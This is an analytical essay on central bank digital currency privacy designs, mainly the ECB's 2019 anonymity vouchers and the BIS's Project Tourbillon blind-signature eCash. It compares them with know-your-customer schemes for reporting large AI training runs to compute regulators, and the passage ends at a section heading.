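# Tiered-anonymity central bank digital currency designs as models for compute reporting

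## Private small payments, identified large ones, and the reporting of AI training runs

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that is a direct liability of a central bank, like an electronic banknote. The balance in an ordinary bank account is instead a claim on a commercial bank, which can fail. Wholesale CBDCs are for settlement between financial institutions. This section concerns only retail CBDCs, which the public can spend in shops. Nijsse and Pinto (2026), in *Central Bank Digital Currencies*, cite a count of 122 countries exploring a CBDC as of May 2026, with 41 pilots under way, and list ten countries whose citizens can already use one.

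Several CBDC designs keep small payments private and tie large ones to a known person. Similarly, some governments want reports of the largest AI training runs, but hardly anyone wants a register of every person who rents a computer. Central banks have worked on the payment version of this problem for years, so their designs are a reasonable place to look for ideas.

### Who gets to see a payment

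A retail CBDC usually has two-tier distribution. The central bank issues the money and runs the core system, while commercial banks and other payment firms open accounts, handle complaints and check identities. *CBDCs* (2021), a chapter from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, argues for this split because a central bank doing everything itself would turn into a large retail operation and crowd out private innovation. Two-tier designs differ in who keeps the records. In one variant, the central bank records every user's balance so that it can step in if a payment firm fails, but this concentrates the data in one public body. In another, it sees only each firm's total, and the firms keep the detailed records.

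When a customer opens an account, the firm verifies the customer's identity through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. KYC is one of the checks against money laundering and the financing of terrorism (AML/CFT checks). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists the other duties that US law places on financial institutions: assessing risk, scrutinizing riskier customers more closely, finding the people who ultimately own a corporate client, continuing to monitor customers, and reporting suspicious activity to the government. A payment system can have either identification at account opening or later monitoring without the other. For example, a bank may know who its customer is but be unable to tell what that customer bought.

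Small cash payments are anonymous, largely for practical reasons, while large ones trigger identity checks. US firms, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000. A CBDC could in theory be anonymous for payments of any size, but according to the BIS chapter, full anonymity would make crime easier and was unlikely to serve the public interest. In the European Central Bank's (ECB) public consultation on a digital euro, however, 43% of respondents ranked privacy as the most important feature, against 18% for security. The consultation was open to anyone, so these figures describe only the people who cared enough to reply.

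"Privacy" covers several different things in this debate. The BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023), the report on a pair of CBDC prototypes, uses three levels:

- A payment is confidential if only a few trusted parties know who made it. A card payment is like this: the banks and the card company know, and the public does not.
- A payment is pseudonymous if it carries an identifier in place of a name, as a bitcoin payment does. The identifier links a person's payments to each other, so anyone who connects it to a name once gets the whole history.
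- A payment is anonymous if nobody can identify the parties from it, as with cash.

The levels are less firm than they look, because enough surrounding data (the time, the place, a loyalty card) can identify the person behind a nominally anonymous payment. The terms are not settled either. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, uses "confidential" for a payment whose amount is hidden, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (Nardelli, De Sclavis and Iezzi, 2025) treats anonymity, confidentiality and auditability as separate goals. Of the 67 papers on CBDC privacy that Nijsse and Pinto reviewed, 33 did not define privacy. For reporting, it is useful to ask "private from whom?". A payer can be anonymous to the shop but known to the bank, and the BIS chapter recommends designing anonymity with respect to specific parties.

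### Training runs and the firms that host them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Its size is the total number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a job.) Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to

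10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Estimating this number doesn't require looking inside the computation. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, as Egan and Heim point out, and chip-hours convert into operations. But a bill shows only how long the customer held the chips, not how heavily the chips were used, so multiplying chip-hours by the chips' top speed gives only an upper limit. The bill also covers more than the final run. Egan and Heim note that repeated refinement can bring a project's total usage to two to four times the compute of the actual training.

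Regulators count operations because training compute is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, and because a provider can measure it before anyone has tested the finished model. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper of May 2023, called compute a tractable but imperfect stand-in for capability, and one unlikely to last as algorithms become more efficient. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told Semafor in September 2023 that harmful tools such as facial recognition need far less compute and would probably stay below any threshold. Egan and Heim acknowledge the same problem with some smaller models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Their scheme is for the most capable general-purpose models, and they would leave the rest to other safeguards.

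Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, rent computing hardware to customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue for collecting reports on training runs from these providers. Large runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, which cost so much that many developers rent them. Each provider serves several developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few providers. Providers also already hold billing records and basic technical data, which Heim and colleagues think are enough to distinguish training from the everyday use of a finished model and to estimate the compute used. They do not think providers can currently verify details such as which data went into the model without direct access to the customer's code and data.

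Some developers own their data centres, so no outside compute provider can report them. Heim and colleagues count such firms as their own compute providers, so that they could not avoid the rules by describing their usage as internal. This formally closes the gap, but the firms would be reporting on themselves.

### Seeing the large cases without recording everyone

Authorities that monitor payments and those that monitor AI training runs have much the same aim, to see the few cases that matter without keeping files on everyone else. Compute customers range from individuals to government agencies, and Heim and colleagues would scrutinize only the few whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also distinguish record-keeping from reporting. In many cases, the provider would hold the information and release it only when existing law requires. Only something like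 a large training run would justify reporting without a request.

Payers worry about exposure of their private lives, while large compute customers, which are nearly always companies, worry that a competitor will learn that they are training a model, how large it is, and perhaps how the training works. European data protection law covers natural persons and puts fewer constraints on data about companies, which Heim and colleagues treat as a simplification. It does simplify the legal position, but it does little to address the companies' worry about competitors, because the compute provider may have a stake in one. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to report a start-up that bought computing from it to build a rival to ChatGPT.

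Reporting also raises a worry about the authority itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argues that any scheme for verifying workloads must protect user data and intellectual property, and warns that some versions could allow far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. As a safeguard, it suggests limiting what the regulator can receive, for instance to data that developers choose to submit for verification.

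The sizes of payments and training runs are probably distributed differently. Payments come in every size, so any limit will have many people just under it. Egan and Heim expected most compute customers to fall far below the threshold and a few to fall far above it. If they were right, even a crude threshold would catch few customers by accident. But they inferred this from the cost of large runs, not from providers' usage data.

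### A rule borrowed from banks

In May 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for AI data centres and compared them to the know-your-customer (KYC) principle in banking. As one option, it suggested that data centre operators report to a regulator any substantial use of compute that looks like a large training run. Egan and Heim, who credit Microsoft, developed the suggestion into a full scheme. A provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. It would complete the KYC check before the customer crossed the threshold, or cut off access. The government would receive reports only on customers who matched a "high-risk" profile.

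Egan and Heim also studied how the banking rules had failed. Once US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could likewise try to split one large training run into parts that each stay below the limit. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information so that a buyer cannot avoid detection by using several of them. They mention that providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. They draw a second lesson from enforcement, since compliance with the US bank reporting rules stayed low from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

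The US government took up the idea quickly. Semafor reported in September 2023 that the White House was considering such a rule, and Executive Order 14110 followed in October. The order called for KYC checks on foreign customers of US compute providers and for reports when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Compute governance mainly took methods for identifying people from finance. It took much less from the newer work on keeping the remaining transactions private, because cloud accounts were never like cash. The provider bills the customer anyway, and small customers have privacy because no one asks for the records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues along these lines that KYC limited to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. That seems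 right for consumers, but the limit does nothing to protect large customers' trade secrets. It also leaves open how anyone would add up purchases from several providers without building the general register that the threshold was meant to avoid. CBDC designs are more likely to help with those two problems than with protecting small users.

### Amount, role and channel

The comparison draws on three designs, which vary anonymity by amount, role, and channel respectively. In the ECB's 2019 prototype, described in *Exploring anonymity in central bank digital currencies*, each user receives a limited supply of anonymity vouchers, and payments covered by vouchers skip the AML/CFT check. In Project Tourbillon, the payer is anonymous to everyone, but the receiver's bank knows who the receiver is. The planned digital euro gives more privacy to offline payments, which are made directly between two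 devices, than to online payments.

None of the three designs simply unmasks large payments. Only the vouchers come close, and even there the size of a single payment does not determine whether it is checked. Under the voucher design, a purchase of a few euros in a web shop is checked only if the buyer has used up their vouchers. In Tourbillon, the buyer is anonymous and the shop is not, whatever the price. With the digital euro, the buyer's payment firm can see the purchase, however small, because it goes through the online channel. The same buyer could pay a larger sum in person, offline, with more privacy, up to any limit on the device.

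The amount of a payment is easily compared to the FLOP used in a training run. It is much less clear who would count as the payer and the payee, or whether a run on a company's own hardware resembles an offline payment in any way that a regulator should welcome.

No published work appears to have applied these currency designs to compute reporting. The closest proposals are the KYC schemes above, which are modeled on conventional banking and set their threshold by amount. The comparison in the following sections is therefore original analysis, and neither the central banks nor the researchers who proposed KYC for compute have endorsed it.

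## The ECB's 2019 anonymity vouchers

In December 2019 the ECB presented a prototype payment system that used anonymity vouchers to let every user send a limited amount of digital cash without an AML/CFT check. EUROchain, a research network of European central banks, had developed it with the software company R3 and the consulting firm Accenture. The prototype addressed the question, posed in the ECB's announcement *Privacy in central bank digital currency* (2019), of how to allow some privacy in electronic payments while still complying with AML/CFT rules.

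EUROchain existed to test distributed ledger technology, software that lets several organisations keep a shared record without any one of them holding the master copy. The Global Treasurer's *ECB explores anonymity in CBDC transactions* (2020) calls the network the first research collaboration on this technology between a large group of central banks. *DCB Services & wholesale CBDC prototype*, a paper from Luxembourg's central bank, describes a system that staff from four central banks built at a EUROchain hackathon, an event of two or three days.

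### The parties and the ledger

The voucher prototype had four parties. Each ran its own node, according to The Block's *ECB builds proof-of-concept for anonymous transactions using central bank-backed digital currency*. The central bank issued the currency and withdrew it from circulation, while two intermediaries served the users, as in other two-tier designs. Ledger Insights' *ECB explores anonymity for central bank digital currencies* explains that the fourth party, an AML authority, issued the vouchers and rejected payments involving banned users. Banks normally run such checks on their own customers, so the prototype moved part of their work to a separate body.

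Users appeared on the network under pseudonyms. A user's own intermediary knew the name behind the pseudonym, but the central bank and the other intermediary did not.

The network ran on Corda, R3's ledger platform. Most blockchains broadcast every transaction to all participants, whereas Corda shares data only with those who need it. Without a safeguard, a user could double-spend by sending the same digital coin to two people who can't see each other's transactions. Corda prevents this with a notary, a service that tracks which coins have been spent. CoinDesk's *ING Bank Devises Privacy Fix for R3's Corda Blockchain* (2019) describes two kinds. A validating notary reads each transaction to check that it is legitimate, which reduces privacy. A non-validating notary only tracks spent coins, so a dishonest participant could get an invalid transaction past it.

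The ECB prototype used a non-validating notary, so the intermediaries had to check for themselves that incoming money was genuine. Most of the prototype's remaining privacy problems come from how they did this.

### Two payments from Alice to Bob

The amounts in this example are invented. Suppose the AML authority gives every user 200 vouchers on the first of each month, and they expire at the end of the month. Alice has 1,000 units of currency and wants to send Bob 30 for a second-hand lamp.

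1. Alice tells her intermediary to send 30 units to Bob's pseudonym, and asks to use vouchers.
2. Her intermediary confirms that she has 30 units and at least 30 vouchers.
3. Bob's intermediary sees that vouchers cover the full amount and confirms that the units are genuine. It accepts the payment without involving the AML authority.
4. The notary records that Alice's old units are spent. Bob has 30 new ones, and Alice has 970 units and 170 vouchers left.

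The units work more like banknotes than like a bank balance. If Alice pays Bob 30 units from a 50-unit entry on the ledger, the payment uses up that entry and creates two new ones, 30 units for Bob and 20 in change for Alice. Nijsse and Pinto call this the unspent transaction output model. Each new entry points back to the one it came from, so the ledger records the money's history.

A week later Alice wants to buy Bob's bicycle for 250 units. She has enough money but only 170 vouchers, so the AML authority has to check the payment. If it finds that a banned user is involved, it rejects the payment. Otherwise Bob gets the 250 units, and Alice keeps her 170 vouchers.

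No official decides which of the two routes a payment takes. Ledger Insights says the intermediary's software handles this, and the ECB says the limit is enforced automatically. Alice can also choose the checked route for a small payment, for instance to save her vouchers for more sensitive ones.

### What each rule prevents

The ECB's design, set out in *The Eurosystem’s analysis of privacy-enhancing techniques in central bank digital currencies*, capped the total that a user could send privately in a given period. A limit on the size of a single payment instead would be easy to get around. If every payment up to 200 units were private, Alice could send 2,000 units privately as ten payments of 200, the same structuring that US banks encountered.

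Vouchers enforce the cap because each one covers one unit of currency. If Alice divides a sum into payments x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, she needs

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

vouchers, which is the same total however she divides it. She could pay for the bicycle with 170 private units and 80 checked ones, but her private payments for the month would still add up to 200. If one voucher covered one payment of any size, she would simply save her vouchers for the largest payments.

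CoinDesk's *'Anonymity Vouchers' Could Bring Limited Privacy to CBDCs* (2019) quotes the other rules from the ECB's paper. All account holders receive vouchers at a regular interval, whatever their balance. The vouchers expire, and users cannot transfer them. The example shows why a designer would want each of these:

- If the allotment grew with the balance, anyone with a large sum to launder could get more vouchers by depositing it. A flat allotment also means that the AML authority doesn't need to know how much money anyone has.
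- If users got new vouchers on request, the requests would reveal who was spending privately and how fast. A fixed schedule reveals nothing, and nobody can run through an allotment and ask for another.
- If vouchers never expired, Alice could save them for two years and send 4,800 units in one private payment.
- If users could sell their vouchers, a buyer could collect the allotments of a hundred people and move 20,000 units unseen. The people most willing to pay would probably be those with the most to hide.

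The rules leave some gaps. With monthly vouchers, Alice can privately send 200 units on 31 January and another 200 on 1 February, which is twice the monthly cap within two days. Longer-lived vouchers would overlap and let her send even more at once. The ban on transfers stops Alice from buying vouchers, but she could still give cash to a hundred acquaintances and have each send Bob 200 units. Bob needs no vouchers to receive the money. The voucher rules would not prevent this, though his intermediary might become suspicious when it saw 20,000 units arrive in a hundred payments.

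Duplicate accounts are a harder problem. If Alice could open an account with each intermediary, she might get two allotments. To prevent this, the AML authority would have to learn that two pseudonyms belong to one person, or rely on someone else who knows. So a fair ration needs reliable identification at account opening, even though its purpose is to let people pay without identifying themselves.

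### Enforcing the limit without a record of spending

The obvious way to enforce a monthly cap is to keep a running total for each user, as Egan and Heim propose that compute providers do for their customers. But that total records how much the user has spent, and whoever keeps it can look at it, lose it or hand it over.

The system gives each user a limited number of vouchers instead of keeping a total of their spending. Bob's intermediary only needs to check that a payment of 30 units comes with 30 valid vouchers, so it doesn't need to know what else Alice has paid for this month. In the passage that CoinDesk quotes, the ECB says that this enforces the limit "without recording the amount of CBDC that a user has spent".

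Vouchers can still reveal how much a user spends privately if someone can count them. Alice's intermediary knows that the month's allotment was 200 and can see that 170 are left, so it can work out that she has spent 30 units privately. That matters little in the prototype, because the same intermediary sends her payments and knows the amounts anyway. The AML authority is more important, because it knows how many vouchers it issued to each user. The scheme protects Alice from the authority only if it cannot also see which vouchers she has used. Later proposals replace vouchers with cryptographic proofs that a user is still within the limit.

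### Who still sees what

According to the ECB, an intermediary handling a voucher payment would know only that its own customer had made or received a small payment. It would not learn who the other party was, so it could not tell what the payment was for. If Alice paid Bob 30 units, her intermediary would know that she had spent 30, and his would know that he had received 30.

This protects Alice and Bob from each intermediary separately. If investigators obtained both intermediaries' records, they could probably match the payment by its pseudonyms, amount and time, and identify Alice and Bob. That may be acceptable, or even desirable, but the protection is weaker than that of cash, which often leaves no such records.

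The bigger leak comes from the money's payment history. To confirm that Alice's units are genuine, Bob's intermediary must trace them through every earlier payment back to when the central bank issued them. Modern Consensus' *Rationing Privacy* quotes the ECB's admission that new holders' intermediaries can see details of payments they weren't involved in. Suppose Alice got her 30 units from Carol, who got them from Dan. Bob's intermediary sees both payments, under pseudonyms. If one of its own customers has used the same units, it can match that pseudonym to a name. It can also track any pseudonym that appears repeatedly.

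Corda's developers acknowledge on a page about privacy that anyone who checks where an asset came from necessarily learns something about its past. One remedy is chain snipping, in which the central bank regularly takes back all units and issues new ones with no history, so the commercial banks that later act as intermediaries have less to look at. However, the central bank receives whatever information the old units carried, as the ECB's paper points out. In *Solving CBDC's privacy problem*, R3 calls reissuance a robust way to get privacy from other users, but one that requires some trust in the issuer.

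The press reports are less clear about what else the central bank would see. Modern Consensus says that every payment would go through the central bank, while The Block describes the intermediaries as handling payments. The Block is probably right, because a central bank that already saw every payment would learn nothing new from redeemed units. The ECB also says that users' identities and transaction histories stay hidden from the central bank, which is hard to reconcile with the central bank receiving the history of the units. Both statements can be true if that history is a chain of pseudonyms that the central bank cannot link to names.

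### Techniques that the prototype lacked

The Global Treasurer lists three privacy techniques that the EUROchain prototype still lacked: rotating keys, zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves. Each would deal with part of the history problem.

Rotating keys are the simplest option. Alice would use a fresh pseudonym for every payment, so an intermediary looking back through the history would see each pseudonym only once. Nijsse and Pinto note that this kind of banknote-like ledger needs fresh addresses to prevent payments from being traced to the same user. The amounts and times would still be visible.

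A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. SUERF's *Privacy in wholesale cross-border payments* gives the examples of a payer proving that they own the money and that the payment creates no new money. With such a proof, Bob's intermediary could verify that Alice's units were genuine without seeing Carol or Dan. The drawback is that producing the proofs takes a lot of computation.

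A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that processes data without exposing it to the rest of the machine. An enclave could read the whole history and report only whether it was valid. Processing data this way is nearly as fast as ordinary computing, but SUERF notes that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to extract information from the enclave.

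Two months before the ECB's 2019 paper, CoinDesk reported that the Dutch bank ING had applied zero-knowledge proofs to Corda's notary service. The Corda page, however, describes converting the platform's checks into such proofs once the technology has matured, which suggests that R3 did not yet consider it ready for general use. The omission of rotating keys is harder to explain on technical grounds. By 2021 the ECB was experimenting with one-off keys and end-to-end encryption for the digital euro, after a joint study with the Bank of Japan that covered several ways of hiding or separating payment data.

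### Is rationed anonymity worth having?

Modern Consensus, which covers cryptocurrencies, mocked the idea by comparing a voucher user to someone trying to cross a room unnoticed while shouting at everybody not to look. The comparison is unfair with respect to the AML authority, which does not receive voucher payments, but it fits Alice's own intermediary better. Alice has to ask to use her vouchers, so if she does it only occasionally, her requests show the intermediary which payments she would rather keep private. If intermediaries attached vouchers to every payment that qualified, the intermediary would learn nothing about her from their use.

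The magazine's more serious complaint is that the vouchers only let a payment skip the first check, and do not make anyone anonymous or even pseudonymous. It seems right that they only skip a check, since the payment stays in the history of the units. But the records are at least pseudonymous, because names stay with the users' own intermediaries. "Pseudonymity voucher" would have been a more accurate name by Project Tourbillon's definitions.

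J.P. Koning, writing for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), defended the vouchers but granted that the sceptics might be right about the vouchers' anonymity. He expected the compromise to annoy both privacy advocates, who would see any limit on anonymous payment as a step towards total surveillance, and the police, who would see any anonymity as a gift to criminals.

Koning wants a limit because anonymous payments make extortion easier. Collecting the ransom is the riskiest part of the crime, because a bank transfer leaves a trail and someone has to pick up cash in person. Bitcoin removes both difficulties, and Koning connects it with a wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fraudsters also like gift cards, which are relatively anonymous and can be used from a distance. But he also points out that cards and online wallets pass large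 amounts of personal data to shops, payment processors and marketers, and that hackers can steal it even from firms that handle it honestly. He had used a prepaid card to make an anonymous donation and found the activation fees high.

A hospital's ransom would be far above any plausible voucher allotment, so the AML authority would check the payment. A fraudster who asks each victim for 150 units would stay within the allotment, but the money would have to arrive in an account whose owner an intermediary has identified. A gift card number can be read out over the phone without identifying the recipient. The identified account may therefore do more than the limited allotment to deter small frauds.

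The slippery-slope worry has more substance than Koning allows. Governments can restrict cash payments by law, but they have trouble enforcing the restriction when two people meet in private. With vouchers, the issuer could halve everyone's allowance for private spending by changing one number, and the software would enforce the new limit the same day. Whether the scheme improves privacy depends largely on what it replaces. Someone who now pays by card would gain a private allowance, but most people would lose privacy if the vouchers replaced cash.

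### What became of the vouchers

The ECB saw no immediate need to take concrete steps towards issuing a CBDC. According to Finadium's *ECB exploring anonymity in central bank digital currencies*, the ECB said that the work was not aimed at practical implementation and implied no decision to go ahead. It claimed only that the prototype's technology could reconcile some privacy with AML/CFT enforcement in a simplified test environment. A test with two intermediaries is weak evidence of how the scheme would perform with hundreds of millions of users.

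The ECB also did not settle how large the allotment should be. Ledger Insights mentions €150 a day, but that is the journalist's illustration. In its 2021 account, the ECB said only that the cap would follow from the regulatory framework. Nijsse and Pinto write that the details of the vouchers were never specified. That is a little harsh, since the ECB published the rules for issuing and using them and built a working version. But the criticism is fair for other details a real system would need, including an amount, a period and a cryptographic design that stops the leaks.

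In 2022 the ECB still listed greater privacy for low-value payments as an option to explore with legislators. Nijsse and Pinto found that by 2025 the digital euro's design no longer included the vouchers, the Corda ledger or the banknote-like units.

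## Project Tourbillon: an anonymous payer and an identified payee

Under the ECB's voucher scheme, Alice's own intermediary saw every payment she sent, and her allotment of unchecked payments could run out. Project Tourbillon, which the BIS reported on in November 2023, has no such limit. However much Alice spends, neither the shop nor any bank learns from the payment system that she paid. The BIS calls this payer anonymity. The shop doesn't have the same protection, because its bank records every sale.

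The project, a partnership with the Swiss National Bank, built two prototypes, eCash 1.0 and eCash 2.0. Both use blind signatures, which let someone digitally sign a message without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum invented them in 1982, and in the 1990s the company DigiCash supplied banks such as Deutsche Bank with electronic cash that used them. It did not catch on, and credit cards took over online payments (Chaum, Grothoff and Moser, 2021). eCash 1.0 is based on the design in that paper, *How to issue a central bank digital currency*, and eCash 2.0 on the design in *eCash 2.0* (Chaum and Moser, 2022). Chaum was a technical adviser to Tourbillon, and Moser, of the Swiss National Bank, sat on its steering committee, so both men helped to evaluate their own designs.

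### A coin from withdrawal to redemption

A Tourbillon coin is a digital file with a unique serial number. The customer's phone creates the file, which becomes money when the central bank signs it. Each coin is worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 units. In the BIS's example for eCash 1.0, a customer withdraws 15 units and spends 10. Suppose the customer is Alice, and she spends the 10 units on a lamp in Bob's shop.

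1. Alice asks her app for 15 units. The app creates four coins, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, each with a random serial number that nobody else has seen. With these she can pay any whole amount up to 15 exactly.
2. The app puts each serial number through a hash function, a one-way calculation that turns data into a short code. It then blinds the code by combining it with another random number.
3. Alice's bank receives the blinded coins, blocks 15 units on her deposit account and forwards the coins to the central bank.
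4. The central bank takes 15 units from the account that Alice's bank holds with it, and signs the coins. It has a different key for each denomination, so the choice of key fixes the value of a coin that it cannot read.
5. The signed coins travel back through Alice's bank, which now debits her account. Her app removes the blinding, and the signatures remain valid.
6. In the shop, Bob's app registers a pending sale with his bank and displays a QR code containing the price, his account and a transaction number.
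7. Alice's app scans the code, picks the coins worth 2 and 8, and sends them to Bob's bank.
8. Bob's bank passes them to the central bank, which checks the signatures and looks for the coins on its list of spent coins. If they aren't there, it adds them and credits Bob's bank, which credits Bob.

Alice still has 5 units, in coins worth 1 and 4, but she can't pay a price of 2 or 3 with them. Her app fixes this by exchanging the 4 for a new 2 and two new 1s, which the BIS calls rebalancing.

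Bob cannot spend Alice's two coins himself. Only the central bank's list can show whether she has already spent copies of them elsewhere, so a shop has to redeem a coin at once to be sure of being paid. Redemption requires a bank account, which requires an identity check, so the rule that prevents double-spending also identifies the payee.

### Signing a number without seeing it

The BIS compares a blind signature to a notary's embossing stamp. A customer seals a document in an envelope, and the notary presses the stamp through the envelope. The customer then takes out the document, which bears the stamp even though the notary never read it.

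The prototypes do this with RSA, a widely used cryptographic system. The central bank publishes an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes, and keeps another exponent, d, secret. All results are remainders after division by N, written "mod N". Raising a number to the powers e and d, in either order, gives back the original number. The signature on a coin with hash h is hᵈ mod N. Anyone can check it by raising it to the power e, which should return h.

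To get this signature without showing h, Alice picks a random number r and sends the central bank

b = h · rᵉ mod N.

The central bank signs b in the usual way:

bᵈ = hᵈ · rᵉᵈ = hᵈ · r (mod N).

Alice knows r, so she divides by it and is left with hᵈ, an ordinary signature on h.

This example uses numbers far too small to be secure. Let N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. Suppose Alice's coin has the hash h = 9 and she picks r = 2.

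- Alice blinds the coin: 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17.
- The central bank signs it: 17²⁷ mod 55 = 8.
- Alice unblinds the signature: 8 ÷ 2 = 4.
- Anyone can check the result: 4³ = 64, which leaves 9.

The central bank saw 17 and 8 at withdrawal, and it sees 9 and 4 at redemption. It can't tell which coin the 17 belonged to, because the number fits other coins equally well. Suppose another customer redeems a coin with hash 7 and signature 28. Alice could have produced the 17 from that coin by using r = 16, since 7 × 16³ also leaves 17. The bank's answer fits too, since 28 × 16 leaves 8. More computing power wouldn't help, because the record doesn't contain the answer. This is why Chaum and colleagues say that RSA blinding would protect privacy even against a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers.

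Counterfeiting, by contrast, is possible for anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11, because they can then calculate d and sign their own coins. The real N is so large that nobody can split it today, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Someone with such a computer could forge money like Alice's but still could not trace hers through the signatures.

The hash prevents a simpler forgery. Without it, a forger could pick 4 as a signature, cube it to get 9, and present 9 as a signed coin. With the hash, the forger also needs a serial number whose hash is 9, and with full-sized numbers there is no practical way to find one.

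### What each party learns

In eCash 1.0, the lamp leaves the following records:

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's bank | That Alice withdrew 15 units, when, and in which denominations | Where or when she spends them |
| Bob's bank | That Bob received 10 units, when, and in which coins | Who paid |
| Central bank | Which two banks were involved, and the value of the coins it signs and redeems | Who Alice and Bob are, or which withdrawal the coins came from |
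| Bob | That his bank has received the price | Who paid, unless he recognises Alice |

The BIS's project page says the central bank can see the amount of a transaction, but the security requirements in the BIS's report say participants should learn nothing about payment amounts. The project page fits the prototypes better, because the central bank has to credit Bob's bank with the value of the coins. The central bank would see the amount unless Bob's bank submitted the coins separately, mixed in with other customers' coins.

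The central bank can also track the total amount of currency in circulation without knowing any names, because it signs every new coin and redeems every spent one. The project team built a dashboard that shows this total and the overall rates of withdrawal and redemption in real time.

These protections cover only the payment system. The BIS notes that facial recognition in the shop or a loyalty card can still link Alice to her purchase. IlSoftware.it's *GNU Taler si prepara a operare in Europa* (2026) points out that with GNU Taler, a payment system that also uses blindly signed coins, an online shop may still need the buyer's name and address for delivery and can track customers through cookies and accounts.

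### An identity check at enrolment, and no limit afterwards

A commercial bank verifies Alice's identity through the usual KYC check when it enrols her, and merchants go through the same check. She also logs in for each withdrawal because the money comes out of her account. Nobody checks her identity when she pays, and a payment of 10,000 units would follow the same steps as a payment of 10.

The BIS's report sets no limit on withdrawals, and its annex on denominations describes an algorithm for withdrawals and payments "of any amount". Under that algorithm, 10,000 units would take 1,253 coins, nearly all of them worth 8. That many coins would be clumsy to handle, but a real currency would have larger denominations. Chaum and Moser calculate that 16 denominations are enough to make any amount, to the cent, up to about $655.

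The technology does allow limits. Chaum and colleagues suggest that authorities could cap how much a customer withdraws per day or how much a merchant receives in one payment. Coins in their design also expire, and customers exchange old ones for new ones, so a cap on exchanges would limit how much anyone could hoard. A daily cap on withdrawals would work much like the ECB's vouchers, except that it would ration the money itself and no one would have to count private payments.

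Chaum and colleagues make this comparison and are dismissive of the vouchers. They expect a black market in vouchers because a voucher is separate from the money. They also doubt that the scheme offers more privacy than an ordinary bank account, since the payer's bank still sees the spending. The privacy criticism is fair, but the black-market criticism applies to coins as well, since people could withdraw them for someone else.

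Chaum and Moser worry that criminals could pool coins from many accounts, by paying the account holders or infecting their phones with malware, to control a large untraceable sum. They consider withdrawal limits only the start of a solution. They propose that every user should have a permanent ability, which they cannot give away, to trace their own coins. At enrolment, the customer writes a secret passphrase from memory behind a screen, with the phone out of reach. A bank clerk asks random questions about it, such as which letter comes fifth. The phone then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the answers match the key to the customer's coins, so the bank learns almost nothing about the passphrase.

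Anyone who collects coins from others then has to trust all of them. A customer whose coins are still unspent can spend them before the collector does, and one whose coins are gone can show where they went. This would probably deter someone who needed a hundred accomplices more than someone who needed two. In its account of enrolment, the BIS mentions the KYC check and the app but no passphrase, so Tourbillon's results provide little evidence about whether the idea would work.

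The prototypes leave crime detection to the merchant's bank, which has to watch for suspicious income and tax evasion. As with the vouchers, identifying the recipient helps against extortion and fraud, and makes it hard for a shopkeeper to hide sales. It helps less when the payer is the person of interest, such as someone who sends money to an armed group through a respectable-looking charity. The BIS concludes that payer anonymity is feasible "while combating illicit transactions", but the project tested only the payments, not how well banks would catch criminals with less information.

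### From spent coins to unspent coins

In eCash 1.0, a coin is valid if it has a proper signature and isn't on the list of spent coins. Someone who stole the central bank's private key could therefore make as many valid coins as they liked. Each would have a new serial number, so none would be on the list.

The central bank might eventually notice that it had redeemed more than it had issued. Suppose it has issued a million units and redeemed 600,000. A thief could redeem up to 400,000 units in counterfeits before redemptions exceeded issuance, and many honest customers would still be holding real coins. Chaum and colleagues propose that the bank then cancel the stolen key and refund customers who reveal their unspent coins and blinding factors to prove that they withdrew them. This would expose no purchases, because the coins had not been spent. But Chaum and Moser point out that a thief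 with a quantum computer could break the replacement key almost at once.

Dividing the power to sign among several authorities also reduces the risk. Nardelli and colleagues describe threshold blind signatures, which are valid only if enough of the authorities cooperate, so a thief would have to break into more than one of them. Dividing the power doesn't help against a quantum computer that calculates the key from public information.

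eCash 2.0 keeps a list of unspent coins instead. At withdrawal, Alice's phone sends the blinded coin for signature as before, and separately submits the coin's hash for the list. When she pays, the central bank hashes the serial number she has revealed and looks for the result. If it finds the hash, it accepts the coin and deletes the entry, so a second attempt to spend the coin fails.

A stolen key is no longer enough to counterfeit a coin, because the counterfeit would have a signature but no entry. The thief could try to find a serial number that matches an existing entry, but this would mean reversing the hash, which the BIS considers virtually impossible even for a quantum computer. If the thief succeeded, the rightful owner would discover the theft when the central bank refused her coin.

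The unspent list also shows how much money is outstanding. In eCash 1.0, the central bank can calculate this from its own books, but outsiders cannot check the figure. Chaum and Moser suggest that a central bank could publish the unspent hashes on a blockchain, which would let anyone calculate the total. The list also stays manageable because spending a coin removes its entry, whereas a list of spent coins keeps growing. A record made at issue shows both what is genuine and how much of it exists, and might also suit permits for large training runs.

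### Why the unspent list needs a mix network

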